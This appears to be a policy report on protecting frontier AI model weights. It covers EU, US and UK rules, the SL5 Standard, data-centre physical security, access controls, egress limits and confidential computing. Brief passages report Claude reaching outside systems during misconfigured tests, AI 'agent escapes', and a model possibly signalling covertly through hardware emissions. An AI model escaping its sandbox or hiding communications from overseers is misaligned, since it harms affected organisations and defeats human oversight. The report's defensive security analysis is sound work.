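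This gives a regulator a detailed account of a developer's defences, but the developer writes it. The Code requires independent security reviews only if the developer's own expertise is inadequate, and the developer would presumably be the first to judge that. The Code also lists mock attacks and rewards for outsiders who find flaws, again qualified by "as appropriate".

### How the Commission has used its powers

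The Commission has been able to enforce Article 55 since 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their availability in the EU and impose fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A company with an annual turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

A European Commission implementing regulation sets out how models are inspected. The Commission can demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. It must specify the technical conditions in its request, which is sensible because each outside evaluator could leak or mishandle the model. The same risk arises in company-run tests, so developers are expected under the Code to secure any deeper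 access they give evaluators.

According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", which are informal talks with the developer. It turns to formal powers, such as inspections and fines, if these talks don't resolve its concerns.

The European Commission nevertheless sent formal requests for information within the first month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, whereas Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One group of requests covered security against physical, human and AI-related risks, as well as outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. The other group concerned copyright and went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries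 of their training data.

Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". That title could give the wrong impression. Mondaq explains that under the AI Act, a request to the provider of a general-purpose model must include a deadline and a warning about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can then evaluate the model itself.

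The Commission has not said who received the August letters. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports only that the companies are spread across the world. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said some leading developers did not get a security request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. Whether a company received a letter is therefore not evidence of how strong its security was or whether the Commission approved of it.

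The summer's incidents with AI agents were a harder test of Article 55. One was OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic had also disclosed that its Claude model got into the systems of three organisations during security tests. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) reports that a testing partner, Irregular, had misconfigured the environment, which left Claude with real internet access. In October the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected European firms and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments. The replies arrived on 24 November.

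Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, calls the October step an investigation and notes that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies. Some argue that it covers only models already on the market, which would exclude a model still in testing. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they become applicable if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

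This dispute also affects protection against theft, because a developer's newest model is often its most valuable and may exist for months before any customer can use it. If the lawyers are right, the law would not require anyone to guard that model's weights until launch. The official's answer would not fully solve this problem, because a quiet theft during testing might have no visible effect on the EU market. The opposing argument relies on Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce risks from a model's development as well as its sale. The Code also covers the "entire model lifecycle". No court appears to have decided the question.

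In early December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies, so the word "investigation" overstated what had happened by then. The Commission had not fined anyone under Article 55.

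### American laws on disclosure

California's SB 53 places its heaviest requirements on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework that includes its cybersecurity practices for preventing insiders and outsiders from altering or transferring unreleased model weights. The law does not list the practices or specify which attackers they should stop. Developers may also redact the published version to protect trade secrets or their own security, which is reasonable but leaves outsiders with less information for judging the practices.

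SB 53 also requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish and prohibits materially false or misleading statements about whether they do. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, so commitments that companies made voluntarily become enforceable. This could make companies more careful, but it also gives them a reason to promise less.

The law's incident rules would probably not expose a theft of weights, because developers must report unauthorised access to weights to the state only if it results in death or injury. A foreign intelligence service that copied a model and used it quietly would not trigger that duty. The EU's Code is broader, since it treats the theft of weights as a type of serious incident that signatories report to the AI Office, but under both the law and the Code a developer can report only a theft it has noticed.

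A company can largely meet California's and the EU's requirements with one document. METR (2025) drafted a sample framework that marks which passages derive from the Code or the AI Act and which from SB 53. The shared format makes compliance easier, but two developers could use the same headings to describe very different levels of protection.

New York's RAISE Act is designed much like SB 53 and requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 deals with audits. An auditor can establish whether a developer follows its plan, which neither the public nor a regulator can learn from the plan alone. But an auditor needs a standard to judge whether the plan is strong enough.

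At the federal level, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The signatories include all five leading developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI), even though Meta refused the EU's Code. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though a company that broke it would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure.

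### Data centres in Britain

In September 2024 the UK government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure, a category that also includes energy and water supply. The designation brings closer government attention and support during an emergency, but it does not by itself require operators to install any protections.

The UK government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025 to legally require large data centres to manage security risks and report serious incidents. The bill set the threshold at one megawatt of capacity, or ten megawatts for a data centre that serves only its owner's business. Any site that trains frontier models would be far above either threshold.

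These duties concern keeping essential services running and secure, so they apply equally to data centres that hold bank records and those that hold AI chips. They could improve guarding, locks and incident response at sites where developers rent space, but they would not govern who may read a developer's model weights.

### Rules that set a level and rules that require disclosure

A developer that published a plan to protect its weights only against amateurs, and followed it, could probably satisfy the security part of SB 53, which requires it to describe its practices and stick to them. If it had signed the EU's Code, it would be in breach, because its Security Goal must include insiders and a well-funded criminal team. If it hadn't signed, it would have to persuade the Commission that defences against amateurs are "adequate" for one of the most capable models in the world, which would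 be difficult.

Article 55 is therefore the only binding AI law that clearly requires a level of protection, but it does not define the "adequate" level it requires. The Code partly defines it, at roughly SL3. Neither text expressly requires SL4. The Commission could decide that "adequate" means SL4 for some models, but companies would have good grounds to object that they had no advance notice.

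A 2023 US executive order required companies training the largest models to report how they protected the training process and the weights, both physically and against hackers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) treated this as a first step. It suggested that as models became more capable, governments could make the protections stricter, codify them, for instance with RAND's levels, and have their intelligence agencies help companies reach the highest levels. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, ending the reporting duty before it could develop into anything stricter.

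There is a reasonable case for requiring only disclosure. RAND warned against using its levels as a standard, and a law that fixed today's list of measures could force companies to spend money on the wrong ones. It would also be slow to change when attackers found new methods. The Code avoids part of this problem by specifying the kind of attacker to defend against and letting developers choose the measures. But someone then has to check whether those measures would work, and a serious attempt to break in would show this better than a written report.

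Publishing a detailed account of security defences also helps attackers, so published plans tend to be vague, and customers and investors can't put much pressure on a company over differences they cannot see. The EU's arrangement, in which the AI Office reads the details in confidence, suits the problem better than publication. It depends on the AI Office having enough security specialists to judge the reports and on its keeping them safe, since a collection of them would be an attractive target.

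The rules also assign responsibility differently when a developer rents its machines. Article 55 holds the model's provider responsible for the physical infrastructure, even in a building run by another company, while the British bill puts its duties on the data centre's operator, regardless of which models run there. A developer that answers to the Commission for a rented hall can control the locks, visitors and technicians there only through its contract with the operator.

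## How are the buildings protected?

Large commercial data centres have fences, guards and locked doors whether or not they are used to train AI models. Google has published several accounts of its own sites, and a visitor's route through one site gives a fair idea of the protection a developer gets when it rents from a big cloud company. None of Google's accounts includes the results of tests by outsiders.

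### From the fence to the rack

Google lists vehicle barriers, cameras, metal detection and laser-based intrusion detection among the defences of its premises, and keeps guards on duty at all hours. Few of its own employees ever go inside. In *One percent of Googlers get to visit a data center*, Wong (2020) describes passing through six layers of security on her first visit as a Google employee.

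Every access point has a badge reader that checks whether the person may enter that layer, so someone with permission for layer 2 cannot go on to layer 3. A door or gate must close before the next person or vehicle can badge in, and one that stays open too long alerts the guards. Some layers also have a "circle lock", a tubular doorway that checks the visitor's badge and scans their eyes. It has room for only one person, which prevents tailgating (following an authorised person through a door), and the eye scan prevents people from using each other's badges, as a colleague of Linwei Ding's did.

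Locked doors cannot prevent visitors with a good reason to be on the data-centre floor from misusing their access. Google (2024) describes how it protects machines from people who can physically reach them. In a conventional data centre, the racks are open, and anyone walking past can pull out a drive or plug in an infected USB stick. Google removes or disables exposed ports and encrypts stored data. "In certain scenarios" it also puts racks in locked enclosures with alarms.

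Google's machines can also respond to a break-in automatically, without waiting for a guard. If a rack door sets off its alarm and a machine inside detects that its case is open, the system can shut down sensitive services, wipe data and disconnect the rack from the network, then move the work to other machines. Google concludes that an intruder who reaches a machine "can't extract any data", but this is true only if the sensors detect the intruder and the wipe is fast enough. This kind of response is also more expensive when the machines are training a large model, and the Foundation for American Innovation points out that the value of lost computing time complicates decisions about containing an attack.

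### What the audits certify

Customers rarely inspect these protections themselves and mostly rely on audits. An ISO 27001 certificate confirms that a company has a system for identifying its information-security risks, choosing measures against them and reviewing the results. A SOC 2 report gives an independent accountant's opinion on whether a company's controls meet a set of general criteria. Both are useful evidence that a company does what it claims, but neither establishes which class of attacker the building would stop, so a site could pass both audits with defences that a state's intelligence service would easily get through.

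The Foundation for American Innovation surveyed these two standards and several others, including NIST's catalogue, and found that they were not designed for AI training. They don't define model weights or checkpoints as critical data. A checkpoint is a saved state of a training run that lets the developer resume after a failure, but it is also a portable copy of the model. The standards also rarely recommend enough protection against eavesdropping on equipment's electromagnetic signals, except in classified settings. The Foundation still considers them effective for the ordinary data centres they were written for, and recommends adapting them.

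ISO has a separate, general standard for the physical security of data centres, ISO/IEC 22237-6 (ISO, 2024). NIST's newest draft on AI data centres, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), covers only the computing environment. It leaves the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff to a related initiative.

### The SL5 Standard

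The most detailed public proposal for such a building comes from the SL5 Task Force, a private group that began work in March 2025 as a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, published by the institute, lists AI companies, data-centre operators, chip providers and national security leaders among the participants. In March 2026 the task force published version 0.1 of a standard for reaching SL5, the top level of RAND's scale.

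In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) thank the heads or deputy heads of security at OpenAI and Anthropic and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, among others, but note that being listed doesn't imply endorsement of the whole document. The web edition, the SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), was updated on 4 June but is still version 0.1, with 43 controls. Its chapter on buildings has the same requirements as the March text.

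The standard is an overlay on SP 800-53, the NIST catalogue, though it is not one of the overlays that NIST is preparing. It reprints NIST's wording for each measure and then fills in the blanks or adds guidance. For example, the catalogue lets the organisation choose where to put entry vestibules, and the overlay specifies every entrance and exit of the protected area. This format lets a company that already follows the catalogue see what it would have to change. The chapter on buildings is separate because its construction rules have no direct equivalent in the catalogue.

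Thiergart and colleagues started with measures that take years to put in place, such as special buildings and chips with particular security features. They want developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. A company can't design and build a new data centre in six months, so it would have to pay for the building before knowing whether it will need SL5, which is a lot to ask of a company competing on speed.

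### Rooms modelled on intelligence facilities

The building requirements come from ICD 705, the US intelligence community's directive on sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), which are rooms for its most sensitive information. The standard divides a site into red and black zones. Staff or machines may process or store protected information in a red zone. A black zone has no network path to that information, though it may be in the same building. Any system that can reach the protected network must be in a red zone, including a researcher's terminal in a San Francisco office.

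This division stops an attacker from getting in through a less protected machine, such as a computer at the reception desk. It also limits where researchers can work, because those who need the protected network can't use it from an ordinary desk or from home.

The walls, floor and ceiling of a red zone form one continuous barrier, with no gaps above a false ceiling or under a raised floor that an intruder could crawl through. Openings for ventilation, power and fire-suppression pipes must not break the barrier. The walls must also muffle sound enough to prevent eavesdropping from outside, which protects researchers' conversations more than model weights. Windows are forbidden unless safety codes require them, and any required window must stay shut and be shielded against radio signals and view from outside.

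People enter through a vestibule with two interlocking doors, so the second cannot open until the first has closed. Sensors check for tailgating, and each person must prove their identity in more than one way. The requirement has a precedent in Google's circle locks, which do much the same job. Inside, at least two authorised people must be present at all times, which makes it harder for one disloyal employee to tamper with equipment unseen.

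TEMPEST measures protect against spying from outside. Electronic equipment gives off faint electromagnetic signals, and an attacker with a sensitive receiver may be able to use them to reconstruct some of the information being processed. The standard requires radio shielding around the red zone and bans wireless devices inside it.

It also requires dedicated power conditioning, because the machines' activity can leave traces in the current they draw. *From Grid to Chip* (2026), a review of power systems for AI data centres, describes how engineers deliberately send data over a power line by superimposing it on the supply and reading it at the other end. Thiergart and colleagues raise the possibility that an advanced AI model could communicate covertly in a similar way, by modulating its hardware's electromagnetic emissions.

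The machines that process the most sensitive models also need shielded racks, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power, across frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. The racks protect against a flaw in the room's shielding and against a device planted inside the room.

Attackers could also get at the data by tapping the cables between buildings. To guard against this, the SL5 Standard requires all traffic from the weight enclaves (the isolated parts of the network that hold the weights) to run through hardened, alarmed conduits whenever it leaves the red zone. Ordinary SCIF rules require this only for unencrypted traffic. Protecting encrypted traffic too makes it harder for an attacker to collect it now in the hope of finding the key later.

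Walls only delay an intruder, so guards also have to respond to alarms. The standard requires sensors at every entry point and motion detection inside. Guards must respond within 5 minutes if protected material is in open storage (accessible outside approved containers), and within 15 minutes if it is in closed storage (locked in approved containers while nobody is in the room). These categories suit documents better than computers. A hall full of running machines presumably counts as open storage, because the machines can't be locked in containers, and a remote site would then need its own guards to meet the 5-minute limit.

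Accreditation is a weaker part of the proposal. The US government accredits its own SCIFs, but under the SL5 Standard the company's chief security officer or site security manager would accredit the building. Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question whether this self-certification provides meaningful assurance. It probably provides much less than an outside inspection, because the officer works for the company that has to pay for any repairs.

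### Sabotage from outside the walls

Unlike a thief, who has to get information out of the building, a saboteur only has to stop the building from working. A data hall without power or cooling soon has to shut down. The transformers, the cooling plant and the fibre cables that connect a site to the outside may all be beyond the red zone, where windowless walls and eye scanners don't protect them. Fences don't stop drones, and the standard's chapter on buildings includes no measures against drones.

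Published assessments describe this exposure mostly in general terms. The Foundation for American Innovation lists operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment such as pumps and power supplies, among the areas that matter more when the attackers are states. *From Grid to Chip* identifies the grid, the software that manages data-centre infrastructure, and the power electronics between them as points where attackers could inject false data or block communication. False readings could make an operator or automatic controller react to a problem that doesn't exist or miss a real one. The American Security Project calls the continuity of computing power a national security priority because US government and defence systems increasingly depend on AI.

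SL5 is supposed to protect the availability of a developer's most critical assets as well as their secrecy, but version 0.1 has much more on secrecy. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet decided how to isolate power, cooling and fire suppression that several red zones share. Some measures against theft could also help a saboteur. An encryption device that blocks all traffic when it fails keeps data secret but interrupts work, and Thiergart and colleagues list backup arrangements for such devices as another open question. Someone could also destroy work in progress by deliberately setting off the alarms that trigger Google's automatic wiping.

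A developer can't recall stolen weights, but it can resume an interrupted training run from a checkpoint if it has kept an intact copy somewhere else. In that case, it mostly loses time and equipment. This supports prioritizing protection against theft when money is short. However, for a government that relies on the computing power during a crisis, losing it for a few weeks might do more harm than theft.

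### Hardware on its way in and out

According to Wong, trucks at Google need approval before they can reach the loading dock, the dock is physically separate from the rest of the data centre, and a guard must be present for every shipment. These steps stop unauthorised deliveries, but not parts altered at the factory or in transit, because guards cannot easily detect changes inside a chip. Google therefore also uses a security chip of its own design, called Titan, to identify legitimate Google hardware.

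Thiergart and colleagues propose inspecting critical hardware before its first use and periodically afterwards, using methods such as X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests. Before accepting a delivery of AI chips, the company would also test a sample of them. These tests would check whether a chip blocks its host computer from accessing protected memory, rejects firmware without a valid signature, and produces a valid attestation, which is cryptographic proof of what the chip is and what software it runs.

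Random sampling is good at catching a fault that affects a whole batch, but it will probably miss a single targeted part. If one chip in a delivery of 100,000 has a hidden implant, a random sample of 1,000 has only a 1 percent chance of including it, and the inspectors would still have to recognise the implant. If 1,000 of the chips were altered, the sample would almost certainly include at least one.

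An attacker who alters a chip's design or manufacture could bypass all the other defences, so the standard also asks chip makers to guard against tampering from the design stage onwards. Developers may find this hard to insist on. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that only a few companies sell the key hardware, which weakens buyers' bargaining position. The US government has a programme of trusted chip suppliers, but private companies can't use it unless they are working on a government contract.

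Repairs bring outsiders close to the machines. The SL5 Standard requires every vendor in a red zone to have an escort from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff, and it requires a log of everything the vendor does. IAPS describes AI clusters with hundreds of thousands of chips, and at that size something will need repair nearly all the time. Waiting for escorts could delay repairs, and tired escorts pay less attention. Google limits what anyone can do at the rack, which is a useful complement because it depends less on somebody watching.

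A failed drive may still hold readable data. Google tracks each drive by barcode from purchase to destruction and removes it if it fails a performance test. Google says staff then overwrite the drive with zeros and check that it is empty. If they can't erase it, they lock it away until they can crush and shred it. Encryption also protects any drive missed by this process, because its data can't be read without the key.

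Version 0.1 of the SL5 Standard adds no rule for discarded drives, presumably because the baselines it builds on already have one. It requires developers to use encrypted physical media for large transfers between weight enclaves, so drives containing model weights would sometimes leave a red zone legitimately. Guards would need a reliable way to tell these drives from stolen ones.

### Existing buildings, leased halls and fast construction

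Most of these measures are hard to add once a building is finished. A continuous barrier has to fit around every pipe and cable, which could mean moving equipment that is in use. Thiergart and colleagues want TEMPEST protection designed into the construction as far as practical. Security features are also hard to add to chips later, because the maker must include them before it finalises the design for manufacture. A developer that wants chips with different features has to ask years ahead and then replace the old ones.

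A tenant has even less control. The UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), a government body that advises on physical security, recommends in *Data centre physical perimeter and building risks for owners* (2023) that customers receive the security details under a non-disclosure agreement when they invite bids. The bidding stage is also the developer's best chance to ask for thicker walls or its own guards, since it can still go elsewhere. After signing, it would need the landlord's consent to rebuild anything, and the work might disrupt other tenants.

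Shared buildings also have shared weak points, such as the meet-me room, where telecom companies' cables connect to customers' networks. For these rooms, NPSA recommends access control, cameras, protected racks, and searches of people on the way in and out. Even Google hosts some servers in data centres that belong to other companies, so a developer that rents from Google could in principle depend on a third company's physical security. To find out, the developer would have to ask where its machines are.

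Fast construction makes mistakes more likely. According to IAPS, US operators increased their spending on physical assets by 40 percent between 2022 and 2024 and are building at an unprecedented rate. The Security Industry Association (2025), which represents makers and installers of security equipment, complains that builders often reuse security specifications from other industries or older data centres. In some cases the perimeter systems don't work when the data centre opens, and the owner must rely on temporary measures.

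The Association's other examples are fairly mundane. Installers have mounted cameras 18 feet up, too high to recognise faces as intended. Tenants' entry systems don't work together, so a shared site ends up with clusters of badge readers at its doors. Some owners have discovered after the warranty expired that key components were missing. The Association's members sell the remedy, so some caution is warranted about how common these failures are. But a state's spies could exploit a camera that can't recognise faces, and fixing it requires no new technology.

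### Can an intelligence-grade room draw hundreds of megawatts?

The intelligence community designed SCIFs mainly for people who read and discuss secrets, whereas a frontier training site is an industrial plant. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, has proposed special zones for AI computing that would start at 200 megawatts and could grow to 1,000. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, which has to leave through pipes and ducts, and each one creates an opening in a barrier meant to have no gaps. If each rack drew 100 kilowatts, a 200-megawatt site would have about 2,000 racks, and shielding every one to the proposed specification would be an enormous job.

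Thiergart and colleagues respond that only an "applicable subset" of ICD 705 would apply. The subset depends on whether the developer mainly fears the theft of weights and encryption keys, or also fears sabotage, AI models that act against their developer, and the theft of know-how. This is sensible, because a hall where nobody discusses research needs much less soundproofing, for example, than an office where researchers talk all day.

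But the authors don't specify which rules a developer could drop in each case, so nobody can yet calculate what the subset would cost. They also haven't settled how much the racks must weaken signals, or whether the machines with the weights need their own racks, rooms or buildings. They suggest that SL5 may need an updated ICD 705 with additions for AI data centres. NIST's (2026) agenda for a July workshop lists a talk by one of the authors, Luis Cosio, on such an addition, called AI705.

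The objection about size is stronger against shielded racks and constant supervision than against solid walls and better doors. A square building with four times the floor area needs only twice the length of outer wall, so walls and fences become cheaper per chip as a site grows. Shielded racks don't, because each new rack needs its own shielding. The need for escorts and hardware inspections also grows with the number of machines.

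A developer also wouldn't need to build every data centre this way. The standard is mainly for companies close to automating their own AI research, which would use their most valuable models internally. Machines that serve older or less capable models to customers could stay in ordinary halls. The Centre for Future Generations likewise proposes several tiers of security, from commercial to defence grade. The saving depends on the share of a developer's computing power that its most sensitive models use, which could be large if they do most of its research.

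## How is access to the chips and the model weights controlled?

An attacker can copy model weights without entering a data centre, because the developer's own staff and software reach the weights over a network every day. The developer therefore has to check who is asking for access, from which machine, for how long and with what software. Anthropic has described its checks in some detail, and OpenAI has described a similar system more briefly. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, OpenAI gives researchers time-limited access, requires several people to approve access to unreleased weights and restricts outgoing traffic. Both descriptions rest on the companies' own statements.

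### One request, from login to log

An Anthropic researcher who wants to run a test that reads an unreleased model's weights directly logs in with a hardware security key, a small device that proves her identity cryptographically. Anthropic says in a February 2026 risk report that its keys work only with specific web domains, so a fake login page can't collect anything usable on the real one. This stops an attacker who relies on stolen passwords, but not one who already controls her computer.

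Her laptop has to pass a check too. Only devices that Anthropic manages and has approved can log in to systems containing weights, which stops someone who has stolen her key but not her laptop. The laptop runs only pre-approved programs, so malware she downloads by mistake shouldn't start. In a May 2025 report on its security measures, Anthropic claimed only that this control and its detection software block "less sophisticated malware". A skilled attacker may still find a flaw in one of the approved programs.

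The researcher then gives a reason for her request, and a second person has to approve it at that moment. This two-person authorisation stops a lone disloyal employee and a hacker who has taken over a single account. It can fail if two people conspire or if the approver doesn't read the requests.

Anthropic's experience with its coding agent, Claude Code, suggests that careless approval is a problem. The agent usually has to ask its user before running a command that isn't on an approved list. Anthropic found that this review appears weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant, probably because nearly everything users review is harmless and they stop paying attention. Requests for access to model weights are presumably rarer and get more care, but an approver who has only seen legitimate requests could become careless too.

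To make approval harder to abuse, Thiergart and colleagues' SL5 Standard requires at least one person from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff to help authorise any operation on the weights. It also calls for technical enforcement, for example by splitting a cryptographic secret so that neither approver can act alone. NIST's catalogue suggests rotating the approvers, which makes collusion harder.

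Access permissions at Anthropic expire automatically, and privileged cloud accounts have to authenticate again every hour. This limits what an attacker can do with a stolen login and prevents staff from keeping access they no longer need. Anthropic's systems also reject requests for sensitive resources from outside approved network locations, even with valid credentials, so an attacker can't use stolen credentials from their own server.

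The researcher's test program also needs approval. Anthropic requires programmers to cryptographically sign every change to code repositories that contain weights or security infrastructure, and asks for extra reviews of some changes. A signature shows who submitted the code and that nobody has altered it since. This stops an attacker from inserting a modified file after the review, but a harmful program that fooled the reviewers would still have a valid signature.

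Finally, a central system logs the researcher's actions, and software searches the logs for unusual patterns. Logging mostly helps against people who have passed all the other checks, because it can reveal what they did with their access. It works only if somebody reacts in time. Google's logs of file transfers did not expose Linwei Ding for nineteen months. Reacting in time is harder with AI agents, which can act much faster than people. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, question whether a 30-minute delay in monitoring is short enough for AI agents.

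Carlucci and colleagues also found that developers' published documents describe access controls, lists of permitted commands and isolated test environments, but don't specify who writes the policies that these controls enforce. Someone may well have that job internally. If nobody does, a company could approve one reasonable exception after another until the checks no longer protect much, since reviewers look at each change separately. Anthropic's 2025 report listed reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls among the work still to do, so exceptions are a practical concern.

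The researcher herself remains a risk even when every check works. Anthropic calls someone a "sophisticated insider" if they have lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. Its security standard does not cover threats from such insiders or from state hackers who specifically target the company. The checks would make theft harder for the researcher, but Anthropic doesn't claim that they would stop her.

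### From divided networks to weight enclaves

Network segmentation divides a company's network into parts and lets data pass between them only along permitted routes. This makes it harder for an attacker who has broken into a less important machine, such as an office computer, to reach the weights. Anthropic automatically tests new infrastructure code to confirm, for example, that two machines that shouldn't be able to exchange traffic can't. Such tests catch accidental errors as well as malicious changes. But where software enforces the divisions, an attacker who gains enough administrative access can change the rules.

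The SL5 Standard uses two boundaries, one inside the other. The outer one surrounds the whole SL5 network, which can link several data centres and offices but has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. Each link between sites passes through at least two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic.

Weight enclaves, which lie within the inner boundary, contain only the systems that have to read the most sensitive weights directly, such as those for training a model, running it or studying its internal workings. All other systems stay outside and query the model through an interface. An enclave runs only programs that the company has tested and signed. Researchers can't write and run code interactively there, which removes an easy way for an insider or an intruder to improvise a theft.

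Experiments that AI models design and run take place outside the enclaves, in confined environments with few privileges. This lets researchers and the models try out unreviewed code without giving it access to the weights.

Each enclave has to fit in one facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. To move more data out of an enclave than its outgoing limit permits, the company has to use encrypted physical media. A thief therefore has no fast, legitimate connection to hijack. Someone who stole a disk in transit would still need the key to read it.

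Developers also have to bring in outside data to train a model. Under the standard, incoming data stay in a physically separate staging area until they pass automatic screening for attacks such as poisoned training documents. People review at least a sample of what the software flags. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best available screening is insufficient against sophisticated attackers.

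### How a slow connection protects a large file

An egress limit caps how fast data can leave a protected network. It works because a model's weights are much larger than its answers. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Dividing that by the connection's speed in bits per second gives the time a thief needs to copy it.

| Outgoing limit | Time to copy the weights | Text the connection can carry, at four bytes a token |
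|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | About 13 minutes | About 310 million tokens a second |
| 100 megabits per second | About 22 hours | About 3.1 million tokens a second |
| 1 megabit per second | About 93 days | About 31,000 tokens a second |

At the fastest of these speeds, hourly re-authentication would help little, because a thief could make four copies before the login expired. At the slowest, copying takes three months, but the connection can still carry 31,000 tokens a second. That is enough for about 600 people at once if each receives 50 tokens a second, which might suit a research department but not a popular chatbot.

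If a million people used the model at once at the same rate, their answers would need 1.6 gigabits per second. A thief using all of that capacity could steal the weights in under an hour and a half. Thiergart and colleagues therefore assume that the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave the enclave, and call for other controls where this isn't true. They also suggest ways to keep the output small, such as removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers or combining results before they leave the enclave.

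The standard calls for hardware to enforce the cap, so that it holds even if an attacker has taken over the software undetected. The cap also limits theft by steganography (hiding stolen data in ordinary-looking traffic), because the hidden data have to share the same narrow connection.

A thief could get the weights out faster than this calculation suggests. Compressing them, for instance by rounding each parameter to half a byte, cuts the 93 days to 46, though the model then performs somewhat worse. The network may also have several exits. If ten exits each allowed one megabit per second, the original file could leave in about nine days and the compressed one in less than five, so the limit has to apply to all exits together.

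Slow detection is a bigger problem, because an egress limit mainly gives people time to notice a theft. Ding went unnoticed for nineteen months, long enough for a thief to have moved six copies of the uncompressed weights through a one-megabit connection. A more patient thief might use only a tenth of the limit to avoid attracting attention. One copy would then take two and a half years, by which time the model could be out of date, although the strongest attackers RAND describes have years to spend on an operation.

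Legitimate transfers create another gap. A developer may want to copy a finished model to other data centres to serve customers, and can't wait three months for each copy. It has to provide a faster route, which an attacker could also use. The SL5 Standard addresses this by putting such transfers on disks, but a company that sends weights between sites over a network has to protect that route another way.

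Know-how can leave much faster than weights. A 100-megabyte collection of source code would need only about 13 minutes on the one-megabit connection.

In 2025, Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* described the company's egress limits as preliminary. Anthropic expected to lower them over time until an attacker would find it very difficult to remove the weights before anyone noticed. As part of this work, Anthropic had already had to find out what data was leaving its systems, which helps with detection whatever the limit. Thiergart and colleagues also list the right threshold as an open question that depends on the size of the model and the attacker.

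### Keeping weights encrypted inside the chip

Encryption protects weights on a disk or a cable, but a chip has to decrypt them before it can compute with them. On an ordinary server, whoever controls the host (the computer that the AI chips are attached to) may then be able to read them from memory. Confidential computing closes this gap, and attestation lets the developer check that it is working before sending any weights. In the design that Thiergart and colleagues propose, the process has six steps:

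1. During manufacturing, the chip maker builds a secret key into each AI chip. The key serves as the chip's identity, and the host can't read it.
2. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware carries the maker's signature and records what it has loaded.
3. The chip signs this record with a protected key and sends it to the system that supplies the weights. The signed record is the attestation.
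4. That system checks the signature and compares the record with the configurations the developer has approved. If they match, it sends the weights in encrypted form.
5. The chip blocks the host from the relevant part of its memory, and only then decrypts the weights.
6. The chip encrypts whatever it sends to other AI chips. It also encrypts its results before the host can reach them again.

Attestation would defeat a hacker or administrator who has complete control of the host. It would also expose a fake chip, or a real one with altered firmware. But it only establishes which software is running, and approved software can still leak data. An attacker who controls the host might send the chip a series of permitted operations that are harmless individually but together copy out the weights. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and find no protection against it in current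 products.

Thiergart and colleagues see two promising remedies. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, has the chip's firmware check that operations run in an approved order, and it doesn't rely on the host's processor for security. The alternative is to merge many small operations into larger units and verify that these can't leak data, alone or in combination. A developer could do this without the chip maker's help, but it would complicate the software. Neither remedy has been proven across the full range of a frontier developer's work, and the researchers list the feasibility of using either for training and other common tasks as an open question.

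Current AI chips provide only part of the proposed protection. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code verification depend on a protected area in the host's main processor, so a flaw in that processor could expose weights on the AI chip even if the AI chip had no flaw. The SL5 Standard calls for the AI chip to control its own memory, so that the host can't override the protection.

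Physical attacks are a more basic limit. Thiergart and colleagues, citing Nvidia's documentation from 2023 and 2025, point out that chip makers exclude them from their threat models, which define the attacks a product should withstand. The makers therefore don't promise protection against an attacker who opens a server and attaches equipment to it. Since the compute cores must process unencrypted data, the standard calls for tamper protection around the cores and the chip's memory, possibly with automatic erasure when sensors detect an intrusion. Until such chips are available, the security of the weights depends partly on the guards, locks and escorts around the machine.

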